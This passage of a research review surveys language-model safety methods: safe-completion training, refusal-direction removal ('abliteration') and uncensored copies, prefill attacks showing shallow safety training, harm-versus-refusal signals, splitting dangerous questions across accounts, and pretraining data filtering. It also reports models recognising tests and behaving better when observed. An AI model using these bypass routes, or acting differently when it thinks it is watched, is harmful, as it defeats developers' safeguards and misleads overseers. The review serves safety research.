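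The user's intent still matters. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give anyone else. The models that score safety and helpfulness take both the prompt and the answer as input.

GPT-5's response to the fireworks question shows the result. The model declined to give the numbers and pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets instead. It also offered to draft questions for a supplier and provide a circuit template with symbols in place of values. A licensed technician would find this somewhat useful, though less so than o3's full answer.

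### Results by type of prompt

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and were meant to differ only in their type of safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers), also differed in design, training data and general ability. Yuan and colleagues describe no search tools or outside filters in the set-up.

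The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labeled the prompts benign, dual-use or malicious, leaning toward the harsher label in doubtful cases. It also marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. The table compares the models with safe-completion training to the refusal-trained ones.

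| Type of prompt | Safety, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | 9 points higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | Similar | 10 points higher | More than 1 point higher |

The dual-use results are the best evidence for the method, because safety improved in both pairs of models. GPT-5's 10-point gain over o3 on malicious prompts is harder to attribute to the method, since the controlled pair showed no such gain. In the illicit category, the controlled model with the new training did slightly worse on malicious prompts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the method better, but GPT-5's other advantages over o3 could also explain the difference.

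The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because the rating scale gives 1 point to a bare refusal, 2 to a refusal with safety advice, and 3 to a response with useful alternatives. A model trained to add advice and alternatives to its refusals will therefore gain one or two points almost automatically.

The helpfulness ratings cover only safe answers, so if the grader marked o3's full answer to the fireworks question unsafe, that answer would not count toward o3's helpfulness. The ratings therefore can't show what a technician loses by getting partial answers instead of the full ones they used to get.

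A separate comparison by people partly fills this gap. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's rules or knowing which model had written which answer. In the controlled pair, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model 30% of the time; the rest were ties. They also found GPT-5 more helpful than o3, by 56% to 32%. These figures combine all three types of prompt, so the safe-completion models could still be less helpful on dual-use questions.

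The reviewers saw a smaller difference in safety. They rated 90% of answers safe for the controlled model with the new training and 87% for the refusal-trained one. GPT-5 also scored 90%, compared with 85% for o3. On this difficult set of prompts, ordinary people still judged about one answer in ten unsafe.

### The severity of the remaining failures

A model trained to leave out details should do less damage when it misjudges a request. To test this, Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model, which did not see OpenAI's rules, grade the unsafe answers by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both pairs of models, the unsafe answers from the one with safe-completion training were less severe. Severity mainly fell from high to low on malicious prompts, and from moderate to low or negligible on the other prompts.

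The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of which only looked dangerous. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's, including 3.7% that carried a high risk. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the number with moderate or high risk fell by a larger proportion than their share did. In the controlled comparison, the new training left the safety rate on biology about the same and raised helpfulness by roughly half a point.

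Human reviewers also saw a drop in severity. In the controlled pair, the share of answers they rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, was a third lower for the model with the new training. GPT-5's share was half of o3's.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own method. The past-tense test by Xu and colleagues was less favorable, since GPT-5 did only somewhat better than o3. However, they used a broad standard of harm and may have counted as harmful some of the general overviews that OpenAI's rules permit.

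### What developers reported in late 2026

OpenAI still measures its models by their safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor any action it takes breaks OpenAI's rules. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of its safety evaluations. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. OpenAI tested the models with outside safeguards off. In its description of the main test, OpenAI does not say whether the models had tools, though a separate set of tests covers requests that involve taking actions.

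The main test is deliberately difficult, but for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used real conversations to estimate how often violations would occur in ordinary use. It expected 99.9534% of the model's outputs to comply with its harassment policy without help from other safeguards, or 466 violations per million outputs. Even this low rate would produce many violations on a service with over a billion weekly users.

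Anthropic's models have not improved as steadily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Both models rarely refused harmless requests. Anthropic does not specify in its summaries of these results whether tools or outside safeguards were on.

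The two companies use different requests and rules, so their results cannot show whose models are safer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit on comparisons between one company's models. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built."

Anthropic's results also show that the prompt affects safety even when the user's request stays the same. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to the prompt, than through the developer interface without them. Anthropic also noted that the model's responses were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable in conversations about harm reduction, where a user may want to make a risky activity less dangerous. Safe-completion training specifically targets this problem of excessive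 detail.

Yuan and colleagues point to a related approach at Anthropic. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, the company reported that it preferred responses that both followed its policies and were more helpful, though without an explicit formula for combining the two.

### Claims of research or teaching

Some users present a harmful request as research or coursework. Yuan and colleagues describe attacks that start with such a pretext and then move from general discussion to materials and quantities. Any user can claim to be a researcher, and the model has no way to check the claim.

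Anthropic checks such claims outside the conversation. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Mythos might therefore fully answer a biologist's question that Fable would not.

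An earlier version had much broader safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but thought the risk of misuse justified it. This was close to the blanket ban on a subject that Yuan and colleagues had hoped to avoid, except that a system outside the model imposed it. A developer may see no better option if it doubts that its model can reliably leave out the dangerous details.

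It is still hard to separate helpful answers from harmful ones, for example in computer security. Anthropic gave several models security tasks with access to tools and turned off the additional production safeguards. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use tasks more often than the other models, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

All of these results assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that models increasingly recognize tests. In automated audits of model behavior, Anthropic found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema argues that Anthropic has barely estimated how this awareness changes what the model does. The audits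 are separate from the tests with single harmful requests, so the size of any effect on the harmless response rate is unknown. But a blunt request for something forbidden is fairly easy to recognize as a test, and a model that behaves better when it recognizes one would look safer than it is.

### Harmless answers that add up to something harmful

Safe-completion training scores one answer at a time, but a user can ask many questions. In the magic example, a user could ask how carpenters hide a compartment in a box, how small a space an adult can curl up in, and how stage lighting conceals depth. No single answer would reveal the trick, but the three together might.

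Suppose a dangerous project requires ten facts, and a model answers an innocent-looking question about each one 95% of the time. Someone who asks about each fact separately has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting all ten, even if the model nearly always refuses a direct request for the whole plan. If they can ask each refused question once more, and the second try is independent of the first, the chance rises to about 98%.

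Yuan and colleagues graded every answer separately, so their experiments cannot show how often this would work. Separate grading also makes their severity results less reassuring, because ten answers that are each of low severity, or that each pass as safe, could together amount to a serious failure.

Refusal training has the same weakness, since a refusal-trained model would also answer innocent-looking questions. Partial answers may make the problem somewhat worse than bare refusals do, because readers can learn from an overview of a dangerous subject which topics to ask about next. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to make refusals more useful by steering a model's internal activations, so that it still declines the same requests but explains why and offers constructive alternatives.

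The main reply to the objection is that putting the pieces together takes skill. A person has to know which facts matter, ask about each without revealing the purpose, notice errors and fit the answers together. Someone who can do all this may not have needed much help. This is a good reason to expect less harm from scattered facts than from a finished plan, but it is weaker if the person can get help with the planning from another model, such as one that no longer refuses.

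Developers can also judge the whole conversation instead of the latest message. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence where the user's intent is typically clear from the context but not from any single message. Astra did significantly better than earlier models. OpenAI also ran some of these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. In another test, automated attackers adapted to Astra's answers over several turns, and the model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in every attempt. Astra again did better than earlier models.

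Neither test quite matches the objection. In the first, the context eventually makes the user's intent clear, but a careful person collecting technical facts would try to hide it. In the second, the attackers tried to get a harmful answer rather than a set of harmless ones.

A developer can combine evidence only from conversations it can link to one person. If someone spreads ten questions over several accounts, or over models from different companies, each system receives only a few ordinary questions about carpentry and lighting. Blocking the whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology, would stop only the questions that a filter can recognize as belonging to that subject.

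## Models whose refusals have been removed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights, and many people have altered safety-trained models to refuse much less often. These altered copies are called uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, with an average of about 15,000 downloads each. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites a survey by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

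An uncensored copy of a model helps show where harmful answers come from because it shares its pretraining with the original. If the copy answers a dangerous question that the original refuses, and the prompt contains no documents, the original probably had the same knowledge. This inference is most reliable when the copy was made without new training text, because further training can add knowledge as well as weaken refusals.

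### The refusal direction

Karne found a measure of harm in a model's activations, which form a long list of numbers for each token at every layer of the network. Each layer computes its list from the previous layer's. A list of 4,000 activations can be treated as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A direction is a fixed way of moving through that space, like northeast on a map, and each point has a score for how far along the direction it lies. With only two activations, x and y, the score along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6x + 0.8y, so the point (5, 10) scores 11 and the point (5, 0) scores 3.

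Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction linked to refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Erasing it from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction strengthened, Gemma 7B responded to a question about how yoga benefits physical health by saying that the information could be dangerous. Because both interventions changed whether models refused, the direction must help cause refusals.

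The effect of erasing the direction varied by model. Arditi and colleagues tested altered models on 159 harmful requests. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of them with its default instructions in the prompt and 79.9% without. The instructions made little difference for Qwen 7B, which gave harmful answers to 79.2% with them and 74.8% without. Altered models can therefore still refuse some requests, especially when the prompt encourages refusal.

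### Uncensored copies without search

Removing this direction is called abliteration, and people now share many abliterated models. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared four small open models with abliterated copies from one publisher on Hugging Face. They gave each model 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, on subjects such as violence and fraud, and harmful SafeArena tasks, on subjects such as misinformation and cybercrime. None of the models in this comparison could search.

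A judge model, Prometheus, assessed refusals and rated the safety of each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. In the table, arrows point from the original model's number to the uncensored copy's.

| Model | XSTest refusals | XSTest safety score | SafeArena refusals | SafeArena safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 96% → 6% | 4.91 → 2.92 | 90% → 10% | 4.82 → 2.72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% → 79% | 4.96 → 4.62 | 82% → 58% | 4.71 → 3.56 |
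| Gemma 3 4B | 98% → 75% | 4.93 → 3.84 | 88% → 24% | 4.44 → 2.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 95% → 47% | 4.81 → 3.30 | 86% → 46% | 4.16 → 3.34 |

These figures come from the revised paper. In an earlier version, *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, Qwen's refusal rates on SafeArena and XSTest were identical in every setting, probably because of a copying error. The revision changes Qwen's SafeArena figures and keeps the XSTest ones.

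The copies refused less often, and their responses were less safe. Any dangerous detail in the additional answers was already in the weights, because removing a direction adds no knowledge of chemistry or fraud, and no document supplied any. In the earlier formula, the change raised the probability that a model answers when it can, while its ability stayed roughly the same.

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) separated willingness from ability more clearly in *Willing but Unable*. They asked coding models of three sizes to add a common security flaw to safe programs, a task whose results they could check. The largest model refused every request, but its uncensored copy succeeded on 88% to 97%. The smallest model almost never refused, and its uncensored copy succeeded on only 25% to 48%. Removing refusals did not give the small model the ability that the large one already had.

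### Limits of the comparison

Uncensoring was far from complete in three of the four models that Yu and colleagues tested. The modified copy of Llama still refused 79% of the XSTest prompts, so its results give only a lower limit on how much harmful material the original could produce. It answered fewer questions than Qwen's copy, but this doesn't show that Llama contained less knowledge.

Some of the remaining refusals may depend on other directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond a model's abilities. Different kinds of refusal had different directions, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals,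 but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories. Strengthening any one direction, however, made models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Several different directions may therefore produce much the same refusal behavior.

The refusal rate also doesn't measure harm. On XSTest, the copies of Llama and Gemma refused similar shares of prompts (79% and 75%), but Llama's safety score was much higher (4.62 against 3.84). A model can respond to an alarming prompt with a vague or cautious answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful. Prometheus did not check whether dangerous instructions would work, so even a low safety score doesn't show that an answer would help a criminal.

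The SafeArena scores are harder to interpret. An explicit refusal that gives an ethical or safety reason scores 5, while a bare refusal scores 4, so a lower score can reflect only how the model refused. SafeArena's tasks were also meant for agents that can act on websites, and a model without tools may decline because it cannot carry them out. The XSTest scores are better evidence of how harmful the answers are. The researchers checked samples of 50 items by hand and found substantial agreement on both refusals and harm.

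An uncensored copy can also differ from the original in ways unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested models on a betting task that the originals never refused. The uncensored Gemma model bet on a rise more often than the original did, by 12.2 percentage points, and the uncensored Qwen model did so by 7.4 points. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), abliteration raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 14.5% to 55.5%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following changed by at most one point, but the score on a test of truthfulness fell by 7.1 points. Most of the knowledge evidently survived, though an uncensored copy may state it less reliably.

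### Search agents compared with uncensored copies

Yu and colleagues also built search agents from the four safety-trained originals and from GPT-4o mini. One type of agent searched Wikipedia and two searched the web. They write in their abstract that agents built on safety-trained models "often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval." If this were true of requests for dangerous information, adding a search tool would be worse for safety than removing a model's refusals.

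Their results support the claim mainly for social bias. They tested bias with questions about stereotypes adapted from BBQ and prompts about discrimination from AIR-Bench. Four models and three types of agent give 12 comparisons on each test. The table counts how often an agent without extra safety instructions did worse than the uncensored copy of the same model.

| Test | Agent refused less often | Agent had a worse bias or safety score |
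|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| AIR-Bench (bias) | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| XSTest (harm) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| SafeArena (harm) | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Both exceptions on SafeArena involved Mistral, and the differences were under 0.1 on the five-point scale, well within the margin of error. A supplementary experiment gives the claim slightly more support. A Llama agent that searched Wikipedia by meaning instead of keywords refused 68% of XSTest prompts and 36% of SafeArena tasks, compared with 78% and 54% for the uncensored copy. Yet its safety score was higher than the copy's on XSTest and only slightly lower on SafeArena.

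The bias results also call for caution, for two reasons. Uncensoring barely reduced some models' refusals on BBQ, from 80% to 74% for Llama and from 95% to 93% for Mistral, so an agent could do worse than these uncensored copies without being very permissive. The researchers had also shortened the BBQ questions so that agents could search for them, producing questions such as "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" An agent that looks up and reports employment statistics may be giving a reasonable answer, depending on how it presents them.

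In every comparison on the two harm tests, the agents refused less often than the same safety-trained models without search. On XSTest, for example, Llama's refusals fell from 98% to between 86% and 88%, depending on the agent, and Qwen's fell from 96% to between 55% and 82%. Refusals fell less for larger models. With Wikipedia search, refusals of SafeArena tasks fell from 82% to 24% for the smallest Gemma 3 model and from 91% to 70% for the largest.

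Yu and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of retrieved content weakens safety. They found that a single document lowered Llama's refusals almost as much as a longer search did, and that making the search more accurate made little difference. But the agents were also told to search and report what they found, and a model told to complete a research task may be less likely to refuse. The researchers mention this possibility, but to separate the two explanations they would have needed to test the agents' instructions without any documents.

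Adding safety prompts raised refusals in 24 of the 30 combinations of model, agent and harm test. These prompts told an agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before searching, and to check its answer before giving it. Only one agent, a Llama agent on SafeArena, returned to the refusal rate of the same model without search. Refusals fell in the other six combinations, including from 85% to 76% for GPT-4o mini with Wikipedia search on XSTest.

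### Safety training in the first few words

A small change to the weights can undo refusals partly because safety training itself may change the model only a little. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their pretrained versions gave to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

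The safety-trained Llama-2 7B began 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see how much depended on these words, Qi and colleagues tested the pretrained models on 330 harmful instructions, first normally and then with the start of a refusal already written for them. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | Safety-trained | Pretrained only | Pretrained only, answer begun with an apology and refusal |
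|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.1% | 85.4% | 1.0% |

The pretrained models, not yet trained to refuse, gave harmful answers to most of the instructions. This supports the conclusion from the uncensored copies that pretraining supplies the harmful content. When their answers were made to begin with a few words of apology and refusal, the same models looked about as safe as the ones trained to refuse, because in ordinary text writers who begin that way seldom go on to comply.

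When Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, safety-trained models often continued it. Their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer. Safety training had mostly changed how the models began their answers, and left the later parts of a harmful answer nearly as probable as before.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write refusals for training put the refusal at the start, and they have no natural reason to write an answer that starts helping with a crime and then stops. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that the training could penalize. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) add mathematical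 arguments that the training signal concentrates on early tokens.

Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into an answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. The models in the original experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the results cannot show how shallow safety training is in the leading models of late 2026.

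### Recognizing harm and refusing

An uncensored model might answer dangerous requests because it no longer represents them as harmful, or because it still does but answers anyway. The earlier finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately is relevant to which explanation is right. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

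They then strengthened each direction in turn while the model processed a harmless request followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly." Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No," although it made the model refuse harmless requests in other tests.

A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post pointed out that answering "No" to this question is different from declining to answer it. If strengthening the refusal direction produces a "No," the direction may control refusal-like words more than refusal itself. The researchers replied that the effect may indeed be shallow, and that the direction may prompt the model to output those words directly. This possibility doesn't undermine their main finding about harmfulness, and it fits the evidence that safety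 training works largely by changing how an answer begins.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal had barely changed in models retrained to accept harmful requests. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports a similar result for a different method of disabling refusals. After refusals were disabled this way, even a large artificial increase in the harmfulness signal produced no additional refusals. An uncensored model can therefore register a request as harmful and still answer it.

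In an intact model, the harm and refusal signals are separate but closely connected. *Knowing without Acting* also reports that when researchers induced Qwen 2.5 and Mistral to interpret an input as harmful, the models refused more than 93% of the time. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions for the two signals in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar in the middle layers and separated in the later ones. Attacks that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal, and disguising it as computer code suppressed both.

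The harm signal often returned after the model had begun to answer. Chua and colleagues found that it recovered strongly with the persona and rewording attacks and less strongly with code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harm grew clearer as a harmful answer got longer. By then, a model whose safety training mainly affects the first few words has already passed the point where it would normally refuse.

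The two signals may also come from different stages of training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-3, whose developer publishes snapshots from throughout training. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral content formed early and had almost reached their final pretrained state by the end of pretraining. The refusal direction was largely new after post-training, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest pretrained equivalent. Removing it reduced refusals on a test set from 25% to zero but hardly affected the model's moral judgments.

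In OLMo-3, refusals responded to a narrow signal of harm and drew on little of the model's broader moral knowledge, which may be why they were so easy to remove. Refusals in Llama 3.1 appeared to draw on moral content more widely, but Reblitz-Richardson ran the full causal test only on OLMo-3, with 42 pairs of requests.

If the harm signal remains when refusals fail, developers can use it as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it that identified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion on Qwen 2, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. Chua and colleagues trained models to link the harm signal more tightly to refusal, before and during an answer. This cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 4.67 without increasing needless refusals.

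Both defenses suit a company that runs the model on its own computers. Chua and colleagues assumed that attackers could change only the prompt, but people who download a model can alter its weights and leave out any detector. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models are still immature. If the weights of such a model contain dangerous knowledge, its developer cannot rely on refusals to keep that knowledge out of reach.

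## Models trained without the dangerous texts

Instead of relying on refusals, a developer can try not to teach a model dangerous facts. Pretraining-data filtering removes texts on a chosen subject before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. They trained otherwise comparable models from scratch with and without those texts, so the texts are the most likely cause of any difference in what the models know. In the earlier formula, filtering lowers the probability that a model can answer a dangerous question.

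### How the filter works

The filter started from 24,453 scientific papers that came with WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons. The papers cover dual-use biology and stand in for material too dangerous to use in an experiment. The filter had three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read about 15,000 of the papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After further checks, the researchers kept 6,178 terms.
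2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few to need a closer look, and they stayed in the data.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, read the rest and estimated the probability that each contained the unwanted knowledge. The researchers removed any document that scored above roughly 1%, so they discarded many that the classifier considered probably harmless.

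The "strong" filter skipped the third step and removed every document with two or more of the terms. The "weak" filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final stage, which contained more scientific and instructional text. Even with the classifier running throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total. None of the models in the main comparison had refusal training, so a low score on dangerous questions reflects a lack of knowledge rather than refusal.

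### What the filtered models knew

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 four-option questions. Random guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. So they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question.

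| Model | Pretraining documents removed | Final-stage documents removed | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, options hidden | General tests (average of four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they lost 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of their remaining lead may come from eliminating wrong options. Extra practice on other multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the same 2 points or so, which suggests that the filtered models' lower scores were not simply due to unfamiliarity with the format.

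General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

The unfiltered model was fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full biology test. On the harder multiple-choice version it scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 65%. The experiment therefore removed a modest amount of knowledge, and the questions covered background science rather than instructions for making a weapon.

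### Absent knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with an unlearning method called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject. On the biology tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the answer options were hidden.

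When the researchers trained the models further on general Wikipedia text, the models with circuit breaking soon regained their scores on dangerous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Wikipedia text had little to do with that subject, so it can hardly have taught the models the answers. The models with circuit breaking must have kept the knowledge in their weights throughout, and the extra training disturbed whatever was suppressing it.

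O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. More training can remove the wrapper. Refusals seem to work similarly, since erasing a single direction removes most of them. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to uncover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. This may be slow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes evidence that models learn less from texts added after pretraining than from the same texts during it.

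O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the WMDP papers to see how much training the models would need to learn the dangerous material. The models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Casper overstated the filter's effect in a University of Oxford news release (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the 10,000 steps as the amount of training that undoes the filter, and estimate that it would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding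 the right texts to be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their estimate that the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on how the filter works. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text toward random values. In their largest models, undoing a filter that removed whole documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing one that removed individual medical tokens took 13 times as many.

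### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A user can also give a filtered model the missing facts without changing its weights. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of the WMDP papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The models answered the questions once without the abstract and once with it.

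The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, as did the unfiltered one. The filter had kept certain facts out of the weights, but the models could still find the answer in a technical passage. A filtered model is therefore safer without search, because search can return a document containing the harmful information that the filter kept out.

Circuit breaking protected against an attack that filtering did not. Filtered models with circuit breaking added resisted giving the right answer even when the prompt included the abstract. Combining the two methods therefore covers more attacks than either does alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

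O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little danger here, because a person with a search tool could read the same documents. This is convincing for the test's questions, which were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, but less so for projects that require understanding and combining many papers. The test did not cover such projects, and a novice might need the model's help with them even with all the papers available.

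The same property could help a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted scientist is using the model.

### Other trials and released models

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic ran a similar experiment on texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored every pretraining document with a small classifier and trained pairs of models with and without the flagged documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing. It did not significantly lower scores on tests of harmless science, code or prose. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning or a helpful prompt would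 restore the lost accuracy.

Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues built, one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at sorting artificial documents into harmful and harmless. But it failed when they used it as a second check on real pretraining data. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether a filter works.

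Later trials examined how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. After document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, up to 5 billion parameters.

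Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters that predict protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data hurt larger models more, because unfiltered models improved faster with size on viral proteins. But training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost at most about $80 even for the largest model.

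In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered data while repeatedly adjusting the weights to make them worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed further training on more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

By 2025, several leading developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that none of them said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is somewhat more specific. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data, and they list filters tailored to individual harms as future work. No one has yet publicly compared a leading model with an otherwise identical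 model trained on unfiltered data, so the evidence comes mainly from models far smaller than the ones most people use.

### Facts that get past the filter

A filter that looks for suspicious documents can miss dangerous facts scattered through harmless ones. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which picked up basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. A model could learn dangerous facts in the same way.

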